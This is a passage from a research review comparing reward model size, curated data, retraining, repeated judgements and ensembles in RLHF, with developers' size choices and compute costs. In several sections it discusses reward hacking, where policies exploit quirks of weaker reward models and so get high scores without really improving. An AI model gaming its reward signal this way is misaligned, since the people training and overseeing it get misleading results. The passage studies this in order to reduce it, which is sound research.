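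Malik and colleagues found the same weakness in several other benchmarks, which predicted best-of-n results well but PPO results poorly across these 17 reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and results after RLHF. In NVIDIA's experiment, by contrast, RewardBench scores and chat quality both improved with the largest reward model, but those four reward models shared a model family and a dataset. A benchmark score is probably more informative when the reward models being compared differ in little else.

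### Does scaling up improve the fit?

Lu and colleagues, who introduced the idea of seamlessness, combined ten policies with ten reward models. All of them came from Llama 2 7B and differed in the amount of training data, which ranged up to 100,000 comparisons for the reward models. After PPO, GPT-4 rated the policies' answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange. Better reward models and better starting policies both helped at first, but beyond a certain quality neither brought further gains.

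To find out why, Lu and colleagues had people compare how two of the policies responded to 1,000 prompts. The best reward model's preferences differed from the human judgments on about 40% of the pairs. The team then estimated seamlessness for every training prompt and removed the fifth with the worst fit. This improved RLHF results by 4.5%, while removing a random fifth made no significant difference. The gain came from a better match between the prompts and the policy and reward model, with no extra parameters.

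They also claim that larger models don't solve the problem. The reward model agreed with people on 60.5% of pairs with models of 7 billion parameters, 60.7% with 13 billion and 60.4% with 70 billion.

The evidence for this claim is thin. The team enlarged the policy and the reward model together, so a better reward model may have had to score responses that were harder to judge. The ratio account would also predict a constant agreement rate at a constant size ratio. In addition, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 66.1% to 67.6% with larger reward models. An improvement that small would be hard to see in 1,000 human comparisons, where an agreement rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

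### Equal sizes, different limits

In all 17 PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, the reward model was the same size as the policy. Excluding the runs with deliberately bad reward models, the best checkpoints scored between 54.5 and 60.7. This spread of about 6 points among reward models of the same size is several times the gain Hou and colleagues got from replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion one. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, but a developer who considered only the size ratio would have missed the larger effect.

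Size improves accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the best reward model that Malik and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 72.8 with 8 billion parameters and 76.1 with 70 billion. But at 8 billion parameters, switching the base from Tulu 3 SFT to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised the score from 68.2 to 72.8, a larger gain than the ninefold increase in size produced. The same switch nearly eliminated the gains from PPO. Among the leading reward models they list, one with 8 billion parameters scored highest, at 84.1, ahead of several with 70 billion or more.

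The evidence that one reward model has different limits for different policies is less direct. Razin and colleagues' experiments with public reward models show that the best reward model depends on the policy, but some policies may not have reached their peak when the runs ended. Their theory is about how fast a policy improves, and it implies a limit on quality only when a KL penalty or a fixed training budget stops the policy early. Both are common in practice.

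None of this refutes the capacity hypothesis, which applies when everything but size is held constant. But the size ratio can't be used to predict results across model families or datasets. A developer can learn more by sampling responses from the policy and checking how accurately each candidate reward model scores them and how far apart the scores are. Even that may not be enough, given how well the Llama-based reward models did in best-of-16. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model in their own training setup instead of using the finished model.

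## Can data, repeated judgements or several models replace a larger reward model?

Better data can replace many parameters. In 2025 experiments, a 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on carefully checked comparisons produced better policies than a 27-billion-parameter predecessor. The evidence for the other substitutes is weaker. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels looks very promising in theory, sampling several judgements raises benchmark scores, and combining several reward models reduces overoptimization but does not eliminate it.

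### How many comparisons a reward model needs

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons as well as the number of parameters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimizing against them raised the gold reward little. Above that threshold, all sizes improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach it, though the team mentions other internal findings that contradict this.

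The small datasets held too little information, and training on them for longer didn't make up for it. A reward model that gives both responses even odds has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. After one pass through 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, and after four passes through the same data it was 0.684. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as the four passes, lowered it to 0.655. Gold reward rose substantially with the extra comparisons but didn't change with the extra passes.

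Gao and colleagues then guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their mix of parameters and data. If so, size matters only because it lowers the loss, and a developer could lower it just as well by buying more labels. Their best-of-1,000 results gave this weak support. But best-of-1,000 moves only 5.9 nats from the starting policy, and all the reward models shared an architecture and learned from the same gold model. The equivalence probably fails for reward models built in different ways, because when Raychev and colleagues compared kinds of story judges, the more accurate kind usually trained the worse policy.

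In the 2022 setup, training a 12-million-parameter reward model on more comparisons raised the peak gold reward and reduced overoptimization, for both best-of-n and RL. The constants α and β in the laws for gold reward changed less regularly with data than with reward model size, so Gao and colleagues did not offer a formula for the effect of data.

### A ceiling that depends on the data alone

Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. Their theory extends the model behind the σ√(2K) ceiling, with independent, normally distributed gold rewards and a starting policy that ignores reward. A prompt now makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. The dataset contains M comparisons, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompt. For any policy within a KL distance K of the starting policy, they prove that

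gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K is the same ceiling as before. The part with M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than find the best of about 2pM candidates. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N), which gives the bound apart from the added 1.

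They also prove that the bound is nearly attainable. If p√(2M) is at least 4, some dataset, starting policy and reward model together achieve a gain of at least

c · σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))})

for a fixed constant c. The proof picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. With noisy Bradley–Terry labels the same result holds, but c then depends on how noisy they are.

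The theory implies that training should use a KL budget K of about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. As an invented example, suppose that one response in a thousand suits a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 3.58σ and the policy can usefully move 6.4 nats. With 3 million, the ceiling is 4.17σ and the policy can usefully move 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons add 2.3 nats and raise the ceiling by 17%.

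The bound holds for a reward model with any number of parameters. This would make data the limiting input, but it depends on the assumption that rewards are independent, which means that comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalize to responses nobody has compared, and extra parameters presumably help with that. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, but they don't connect it to model size.

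The theory also explains a plateau better than it explains overoptimization. In the proof of attainability, the reward model's score is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimizing it can't lower gold reward on average.

To test the predicted growth, the team trained proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and measured the highest gold reward that each reached in best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M), the predicted form, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in log M explained 99.0%, a line in √M 80.3%, and a line in M 57.1%. Only the larger proxies with noise-free labels gave significant evidence for √(log M) over log M. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

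More comparisons raised the peak again, this time with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and no policy training. The returns diminish quickly. On the fitted line, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add less than a third of what going from 600 to 300,000 added. The law also doesn't show how many extra labels would make up for having fewer parameters, because the team fitted it separately for each proxy size.

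### When extra data needs extra parameters

Both studies used synthetic labels from a single gold model. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead trained reward models on 15 million comparisons drawn from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. It started from Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and measured the loss on three kinds of test.

More data helped models of every size on adversarial tests, which contain polished responses with errors or omissions. On the six objective tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics and programming, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve with more data. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved on all six. On subjective tests, which record the preferences of people or of GPT-4, more data did not reduce the loss at any size. The 7-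 and 72-billion models performed about equally well on these tests, and the smallest model did worse.

The team then fine-tuned reward models on ordinary preference datasets, with and without prior training on StackExchange. The accuracies below are for pairs of responses in which one is correct, and are corrected for style.

| Training data | MATH, 7B | MATH, 72B | Programming, 7B | Programming, 72B | Knowledge, 7B | Knowledge, 72B |
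|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs (HelpSteer2) | 71.0 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 70.2 |
| The same, after StackExchange | 71.6 | 77.2 | 73.6 | 78.8 | 66.5 | 75.0 |
| 800,000 pairs (RLHFlow) | 79.0 | 79.4 | 75.1 | 82.3 | 68.0 | 79.0 |

With only 7,000 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the 7-billion one at mathematics or programming. It did better on both tests only after training on millions of StackExchange comparisons, which helped the smaller model much less. On these tests, data and model size were complements, each increasing the benefit of the other.

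Data could also substitute for parameters, but only on some tests. In mathematics, the 7-billion model with 800,000 pairs easily beat the 72-billion model with 7,000, by 79.0 to 69.9. On general knowledge it still lost, 68.0 to 70.2. This makes sense if a reward model learns what to look for from comparisons but gets its facts mostly from pretraining. (The datasets differ in quality as well as quantity, so the comparison is approximate.)

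The subjective tests matter most for RLHF, and Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the progress on them is hidden by the effects of style. As data and model size grew, the reward models relied less on length and formatting, but many of the test labels still favor longer, more formatted responses. After a correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did score higher than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-labeled tests, although more data still didn't help.

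More data also made the reward model rely less on length as it trained. On held-out pairs where people preferred the longer answer, the model was right 82% of the time almost from the start. Where people preferred the shorter answer, its accuracy started at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. NVIDIA's researchers attributed the bias toward longer answers to small reward models, but a small dataset can also cause it.

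The StackExchange data improved policy training even when the reward model was already large. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house preferences, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train the 32-billion-parameter policy QwQ-32B with GRPO. The policy trained with the WorldPM version scored higher on all eight benchmarks, including 93.1 against 91.1 on ArenaHard and a 4.6-point gain on the team's own creative writing test. These are final scores, so they don't show where either policy would have peaked.

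### Small reward models with cleaner data

The strongest case for replacing parameters with data comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million curated comparisons. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 on seven reward model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. The larger model still scored higher on RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

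Curation mattered more than quantity. Annotators first checked a small set of comparisons under a strict protocol, using search engines and language models. The team then found pairs similar to those its current reward model got wrong and had language models label them, guided by the annotators' verdicts on similar cases. After eight rounds, reward models trained on the accumulated data filtered the remaining millions of pairs. Humans fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs.

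In an ablation on an earlier version of the data, reward models trained on the original labels averaged 72.2 by the eighth round, barely above their starting 70.0. Filtering the data with human guidance and reversing wrong labels raised the average to 83.0. When language models did the same job without human guidance, the average was only 74.5. Merging existing datasets didn't help either. A reward model trained on all the popular open datasets together averaged 68.9, half a point below one trained on the best single dataset.

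This qualifies the data sweep by Gao and colleagues, whose gold model never mislabeled a pair by its own standard. With real preference data, ten times as many comparisons may add little unless the mislabeled pairs are removed. Curation also helped with subjective judgements, where WorldPM's raw votes had not. On a test of real users' preferences, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.2, while two of the 8-billion-parameter models trained on curated data scored 70.6 and 77.3.

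Larger reward models still scored higher after the data was curated. Those built on Qwen3 averaged 70.9 with 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 with 1.7 billion, 77.8 with 4 billion and 79.3 with 8 billion. Better data raised scores at every size, but these results don't show that models above 8 billion parameters would bring no further gain. The team left out larger models because of their cost. The choice of pretrained model also mattered, since the version built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8, well above the Qwen3 model of the same size.

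Liu and colleagues also trained policies, which most papers on reward model data don't do. The table gives each policy's average score on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork model, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
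| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The 4-billion-parameter reward model was about half the size of each policy, and the 27-billion-parameter one was more than three times their size, but the smaller one trained better policies. The Llama policy gained 5.0 points over supervised fine-tuning with the small reward model and 1.2 with the large one. The Qwen policy's gains were closer, at 10.2 and 9.0 points. Choosing a reward model only by its size relative to the policy would have led to the worse choice in both cases.

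The comparison somewhat favors the new models. The training prompts came from the same pool as the team's curated preference data, and Malik and colleagues found that PPO works better when its prompts resemble those used to train the reward model. Language models grade these chat benchmarks, so part of the gain could come from style. The table has only final scores, so it can't show whether the cleaner data delayed the peak or just made the policy learn more by the time training stopped.

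### Fresh labels during training

A developer can also collect some of the labels after RLHF has begun. People compare responses from the current policy, the developer trains a new reward model on those comparisons, and RLHF continues. Gao and colleagues used their RL law, R = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance, to estimate the benefit of doing this.

Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

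R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining adds βd log k. In the earlier invented example, the small reward model had α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, and gold reward peaked at 1.48 when d was 7.39. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add 0.2 × 7.39 × log 4, or about 2.05, and bring gold reward to 3.53. Switching to the larger reward model in that example, with β = 0.18, raised the peak by only 0.38.

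A benefit this large is hard to believe, and the formula becomes less plausible with more rounds. With k rounds, the peak is k times as high and occurs at k times the original distance. Four rounds could therefore reach 5.91, nearly six standard deviations above the starting policy's average. The formula in effect treats each round as a complete RLHF run that gains as much as the one before.

Much of the predicted benefit comes from the start of each round, where the law is least reliable because its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail when rounds become too short. One alternative they rejected avoids the infinite slope by using log(1 + d) instead of log d. With the same constants, it gives 1.60 for four rounds instead of 2.05, and no number of rounds could add more than 3.14.

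The constants are also unlikely to stay the same, because each round starts with a better policy that has less room to improve. If α and β both shrank by a quarter with each round, four rounds would add 0.93 instead of 2.05. That is still more than the larger reward model adds, so retraining may be worthwhile even if the formula greatly overestimates the gain.

Training new reward models also requires more labels. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, which probably requires about as many comparisons each time. Splitting a fixed budget of 8,000 comparisons into four separate sets would leave each reward model at the 2,000-comparison threshold. Reusing old comparisons would reduce the number of new labels needed, although the old ones judge outputs from an earlier policy.

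Gao and colleagues only calculate the effect of retraining and leave the experiment to future work, so they don't show that the peak moves. Experiments by Razin and colleagues give some indirect support, because reward models that had learned from the policy's own responses initially raised gold reward faster than one trained only on other models' responses. Fresh labels address this mismatch but, by Gao and colleagues' reasoning, not the ordinary noise that lowers α.

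### Several judgements from one reward model

A conventional reward model always gives the same response the same score, so repeating the judgement adds no information, but a generative reward model can write a different judgement each time. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a 27-billion-parameter generative reward model that makes use of this variation. For each judgement, it writes principles for a good answer, then a critique based on them, and derives a score. The system samples many judgements in parallel and combines their scores by voting. Adding a separate "meta" reward model improves on plain voting.

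Averaging several judgements could work almost as well as using a larger reward model if the judgements' errors were independent. In the invented example of a strong policy near the start, a small reward model's noise had a variance of 0.25, and only 17% of each apparent gain was real. Averaging 16 independent judgements would cut the variance to 0.016 and raise the real share to 76%, compared with 83% for the larger reward model in that example.

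Errors that recur in every judgement don't average out. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on three quarters of all pairs, but only 20% of the time on the remaining quarter, where an attractive style misleads it. One judgement per pair gives 65% accuracy, and a majority vote over a very large number of judgements gives 75%. But on the misleading quarter, the majority vote is almost always wrong, while a single judgement is wrong 80% of the time. This is a problem for RLHF because consistent errors do the most damage there.

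The DeepSeek researchers report that sampling more judgements from the 27-billion-parameter model improved performance more than enlarging the model, with sizes tested up to 671 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues collected benchmark results in which adding the meta reward model raised DeepSeek-GRM's average on four benchmarks from 70.8 to 72.8, but its accuracy on a test of picking the best of several responses rose only from 61.0% to 61.1%.

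J1, another family of judges in the same collection, allows a more direct comparison between repeated judgements and model size. It has versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each scored with and without a majority vote over 32 judgements.

| Judge | Human preferences | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| J1, 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| J1, 8B, 32 votes | 60.6 | 61.9 |
| J1, 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| J1, 70B, 32 votes | 67.0 | 73.7 |

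Voting over 32 judgements raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on correctness by 2.7 points, while using the 70-billion-parameter judge instead raised it by 13.7. If the texts are equally long, 32 judgements from the small model take over three times as much computation as one from the large model. The small judge apparently repeats most of its errors from one judgement to the next. The benefit of sampling depends on the judge, and DeepSeek-GRM may do better because it writes new principles each time, which makes its judgements more varied.

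These figures measure how well a model judges fixed responses. They don't show that repeated judgement raises or delays the peak of a policy trained against it. Such training would also take a lot of compute, since judging 16 responses per prompt 32 times each means 512 judgements.

### Several reward models at once

An ensemble scores each response with several separately trained reward models. Averaging their scores removes some noise, but a more cautious rule also uses their disagreement. A worst-case reward takes the lowest score, and an uncertainty-weighted reward subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

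worst case: r(x, y) = min over i of rᵢ(x, y)

uncertainty-weighted: r(x, y) = mean of rᵢ(x, y) − w · variance of rᵢ(x, y)

Here rᵢ is the score from the i-th reward model and w sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three reward models give an ordinary good answer 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and give a strange answer 1.5, 1.6 and −0.4. The strange answer has the higher average, 0.9 against 0.8. But the ordinary answer scores higher under both cautious rules, with a worst case of 0.7 against −0.4 and, for w = 0.5, an uncertainty-weighted reward of 0.80 against 0.48.

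Combining several reward models with a cautious rule could raise the peak without a larger model. Reward models trained on the same comparisons should agree on responses like those in the data and differ more on unfamiliar ones, which drive overoptimization. A cautious rule gives the policy less reward for these unfamiliar responses, so it addresses the errors that Gao and colleagues associate with β.

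An ensemble fails when its reward models share a mistake. If three reward models all overrate length, a padded answer gets three high scores and no penalty. Aouad and colleagues cite Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) as evidence that ensembles can reduce the harm from overoptimization. The second paper's title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Among the substitutes that need no new labels, only ensembles have evidence about overoptimization itself.

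Two related models can add little to each other, as an example from Liu and colleagues shows. They used reward models to decide which preference labels to keep and which to reverse, then asked people whether they agreed with these decisions.

| Reward models used | Agreement on kept labels | Agreement on reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Earlier Skywork, 27B | 72% | 61% |
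| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| New model trained on labels from language models | 78% | 79% |
| New model trained on human-checked labels | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two earlier models did no better than using the larger one alone. Combining the new ones, which were trained on different labels, helped a little, but the gain was much smaller than the difference between the old and new models. This test used fixed pairs, and an ensemble may matter more when a policy is being optimized to produce high-scoring responses.

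An ensemble of five reward models with 1 billion parameters each takes about as much computation to score a response as a single 5-billion-parameter model. It should therefore be judged against one larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and it can do better only if its members make different errors.

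## Which sizes have developers paired, and why?

The reward models that developers have disclosed range from about one thirtieth of the policy's size to about nine times its size. In 2022 OpenAI used a small reward model for its largest policy, partly to save computation. Anthropic used a reward model the same size as its largest policy, and Meta apparently did too. Since late 2025, NVIDIA has used reward models several times larger than its smaller policies. Saving computation explains some of this variation. Developers also have no larger model of their own to pair with their largest policy.

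### OpenAI's single small reward model

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, so the ratio of reward model size to policy size fell from 4.6 to 0.03. They give three reasons: the small reward model saved a lot of computation, training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable, and using the same reward model made it easier to compare policies of different sizes.

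They note that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, and they don't claim that the small model judged better. The instability mattered because they also used the reward model's weights to initialize PPO's critic.

In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models "led to equally strong PPO models", which is some evidence against the capacity hypothesis. But the team trained each policy on 256,000 responses with a KL penalty, which may have kept the policy close to its starting point. Near that point, the RL law of Gao and colleagues predicts little difference between reward models.

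Small reward models were apparently still common in April 2024, when *RLHF Deciphered* described the reward model as "usually much smaller than the language model".

### Anthropic's training and test models

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on people's choices between chat responses. Their accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size.

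To test how well these reward models held up under optimization, the team split the comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They then trained a policy against a "train" model from one half and scored it with "test" models from the other. If the policy learned to exploit quirks of the train model, its train score should rise faster than its test scores.

The team trained policies of all seven sizes against the 52-billion-parameter train model, then trained each size again with a train model of its own size. Train and test scores agreed early in every run, but the test scores eventually fell below the train scores. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained with small reward models of their own size eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

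This is evidence for the capacity hypothesis, because a small policy did better with the large reward model than with a small one. It is also evidence that the size ratio isn't the only cause, since robustness varied with size even when the ratio stayed at one.

The team calls these experiments "not conclusive" because the train and test models may share weaknesses. The 52-billion-parameter test model may also agree with the 52-billion-parameter train model partly because they are so similar. Almost all the comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small policies wrote responses unlike those the reward models were trained on. Some of their runs became unstable and ended early.

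Anthropic found that, with the same reward model, policies of different sizes gained score at about the same rate per unit of the square root of the KL distance. Gao and colleagues later found smaller gains for a larger policy. The results may differ because Anthropic measured gains with another reward model trained on human labels, while Gao and colleagues used a synthetic gold model.

Anthropic's results support one premise of the ratio account, that better responses are harder to judge. The final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time for responses from the original model, 70% for responses selected by best-of-n, and 67% for responses from policies trained with RLHF. This drop doesn't show that the reward model was too small, because people may also have found the pairs of better responses harder to judge, and the reward model had been trained on fewer comparisons of responses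 from RLHF policies.

Anthropic's remedy was to collect fresh comparisons about once a week. In a controlled test, it trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, each with a reward model that had learned from about 44,000 comparisons. One reward model's comparisons covered only the original model's responses, while the other's were an even mixture that included best-of-n and RLHF responses. People clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Fresh labels therefore improved the policy with model size and the number of comparisons held fixed, an effect that Gao and colleagues had only estimated from their scaling law.

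### Meta's argument for shared knowledge

*Llama 2* (2023) describes chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat models so that both would have the same information. Meta argued that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favor hallucinations (invented facts).

A reward model that lacks the facts to check an answer can only score how convincing it sounds, so it may reward a false one. In an example from Anthropic's paper, someone asks how US presidential elections work. The assistant admits in one response that it doesn't know, and in the other gives a fluent explanation that wrongly puts the total number of electors at 270 (it is 538). Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the fluent explanation.

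A reward model that has more knowledge than the policy might also encourage hallucinations, though less directly. It would reward correct details that the policy can only guess, so the policy might learn to guess more often. But equal knowledge has a drawback too, because the reward model can't correct a factual error that both models have learned. The argument therefore supports a common origin more clearly than equal size. The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues also suggest that a common origin matters.

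Meta's evidence about size comes from accuracy curves, which show that larger reward models were more accurate with a similar amount of data and that accuracy was still improving after more than a million comparisons. Meta concludes that, other things being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model. Later experiments, including those by Razin and colleagues, show that this is often false when other things are not equal.

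Accuracy also depended heavily on how clearly labelers preferred one response to the other. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right 80.7% of the time when labelers called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. People also agree less on these harder comparisons, so a larger reward model could close only part of the gap.

Meta used only its largest policy, with 70 billion parameters, for one compute-intensive step. That policy generated many responses, a reward model selected the best, and the policy trained on them. The smaller policies trained on the same selected responses, so they benefited from the larger policy's ability. Meta checked for overoptimization with a more general reward model and hadn't yet seen any, possibly because it updated its reward models often.

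### Larger judges since late 2025

NVIDIA paired its 8- and 14-billion-parameter *Nemotron-Cascade* policies with a 72-billion-parameter reward model in December 2025. Its stated reasons were that larger reward models handle unfamiliar responses better and are less influenced by style. Its comparison of four reward model sizes partly supported this.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the same month, uses a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters to train a 30-billion-parameter policy. Both are mixture-of-experts models, using 22 billion and 3 billion parameters per token, respectively. The reward model is therefore about 8 times as large as the policy by total parameters and 7 times by active parameters. NVIDIA chose a generative reward model because it expected one to generalize better and be exploited less. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) replaced the 72-billion-parameter reward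 model with the same kind of 235-billion-parameter generative model.

NVIDIA trained this judge on human preferences before using it. The story experiments of Raychev and colleagues suggest that training the judge matters. The gold rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 961 with a trained Answer-Only judge of the same size, and at 476 with an off-the-shelf one.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) comes closest to giving the ratio account as a reason for a design choice. NVIDIA observed that policies exploited the reward model more as they became larger and more capable, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable. It therefore built its reward model from the fine-tuned version of Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active.

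This observation isn't a controlled comparison, and NVIDIA increased the judge's training data along with its size. The observation fits the early peak that Raychev and colleagues found with an 8-billion-parameter policy and a smaller Thinking judge. It conflicts with the 2022 experiment, in which a larger policy didn't exploit the reward model any faster, though the policies in that experiment were much weaker.

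The Ultra setup is close to a policy that judges its own responses, though the judge is a separately trained copy. NVIDIA can change the judge's criteria without retraining it by giving it different written principles. The policy trained this way is a "chat teacher", one of the specialized teachers that the final Ultra model learns from.

Four months later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described a variant of Ultra's judge trained to reason more briefly. This judge was used to train an alignment teacher, presumably the size of Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active (*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, 2026). If the judge kept Ultra's size, it was about 4.6 times as large as the teacher.

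Small reward models are still in use, even with large policies. Shopee trained CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model on the scale of a hundred billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter generative reward model (*Each Prompt Matters*, 2025). Shopee chose the reward model's base model for its reasoning ability. When a reference answer is available, the reward model only has to judge whether the policy's response is at least as good, which probably makes a small reward model more workable.

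The table uses total parameters for the mixture-of-experts models.

| Date | Policy | Reward model | Size ratio | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT, 1.3B, 6B and 175B | 6B | 4.6, 1 and 0.03 | Lower cost, stable training, easier comparison |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's assistant, 52B | 52B | 1 | None for the pairing, but larger reward models were more robust |
| July 2023 | Llama 2, 70B | 70B (implied) | 1 | Reward model should know what the policy knows |
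| December 2025 | Nemotron-Cascade, 8B and 14B | 72B | 9 and 5 | Copes better with unfamiliar responses and style |
| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | 235B | 8 | Generative judges generalize better |
| December 2025 | CompassMax-V3-Thinking, about 100B or more | 8B | Below about 0.1 | Judge's base model reasons well |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550B | 550B | 1 | Large policies exploit weaker judges |
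| October 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super, 120B | 550B (implied) | 4.6 | Reuses Ultra's judge, with shorter reasoning |

Half of these rows are NVIDIA's, so the table can't show what most developers do. Some reports also leave out the reward model's size. *Gemma* (2024), for example, describes the preference data and training loss for Google's reward model but gives no parameter count. It also doesn't give the size of the "high capacity model" that compared responses to help tune the training and limit reward hacking.

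The high ratios also reflect which models were available. NVIDIA could use a much larger model to judge an 8-billion-parameter policy, but for Ultra it used a judge of equal size. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter and Meta's 70-billion-parameter models, like Ultra, were the largest in their series. A ratio of one for a developer's largest model therefore doesn't show that the developer thinks that ratio is best.

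### The cost of a 72-billion-parameter reward model

By the earlier rule of thumb, a model uses about 2 operations per parameter to read or generate a token and 6 to train on it. An 8-billion-parameter policy that generates each token and trains on it once therefore uses about 64 billion operations per token. A 72-billion-parameter reward model uses about 144 billion to read each token, more than twice as much.

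It doesn't have to read every token, though, because in the thinking mode of *Nemotron-Cascade* it scores only the text after the reasoning. With P for the policy's size, R for the reward model's size and f for the share of generated tokens that the reward model reads, the added cost as a fraction of the policy's cost is

2Rf / 8P = (R/P) · f/4

Assuming the final answer makes up a fifth of the response, the reward model adds 45% to the compute an 8-billion-parameter policy needs.

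| Policy | Reward model | Added cost, whole response | Added cost, final fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8B | 25% | 5% |
| 8B | 72B | 225% | 45% |
| 14B | 72B | 129% | 26% |

The estimate ignores prompts and assumes one update per response and no KL penalty, as in NVIDIA's recipe. (A KL penalty would require a frozen copy of the starting policy to process each response too.)

That figure is also too low for NVIDIA's unified 8-billion-parameter model, which answered half its training prompts without reasoning first, so the reward model read those responses in full. If answers are the same length in both modes and the reasoning is four times as long as the answer, the reward model reads a third of all tokens and adds 75%. It also reads the whole response whenever the policy hits the limit of about 12,000 tokens before finishing its reasoning.

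The number of operations is only a rough guide to running time. An ordinary reward model probably adds less than 45% to the running time, because it can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, while the policy has to generate them one at a time.

Training the reward model takes additional compute. If each response in NVIDIA's 82,000 pairs has about 1,000 tokens, one pass through the pairs takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. The policy's 800 training steps, with 128 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and an assumed 5,000 tokens per response, take about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the reward model would add 27% to that, although a developer can reuse the reward model for several policies.

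The reward model is needed only during training, while a larger policy uses more compute for every answer it generates. This makes a large reward model attractive for a small policy that will serve many users, especially since doubling the judge's size adds nearly as many Elo points as doubling the policy's in Raychev and colleagues' fit for Thinking judges.

### Generative judges and memory

A generative judge takes more compute because it writes out its reasoning and compares responses in pairs. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the policy writes 16 responses per prompt, which form 120 possible pairs. Instead of comparing every pair, NVIDIA arranges the responses in a ring and compares each with the next. This takes only 16 comparisons, and each response appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces the effect of any preference the judge has for either position.

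Suppose a response has 5,000 tokens, of which 1,000 are the final answer, and the judge writes 2,000 tokens per comparison. Computation depends on active parameters, so the policy uses 24 billion operations per token and the judge 44 billion.

| Comparisons per prompt | Judge's cost relative to the policy's |
|---|---|
| All 120 pairs | 11 times |
| Ring of 16 | 1.5 times |
| Ring of 16, with half as much judge reasoning | 1.1 times |

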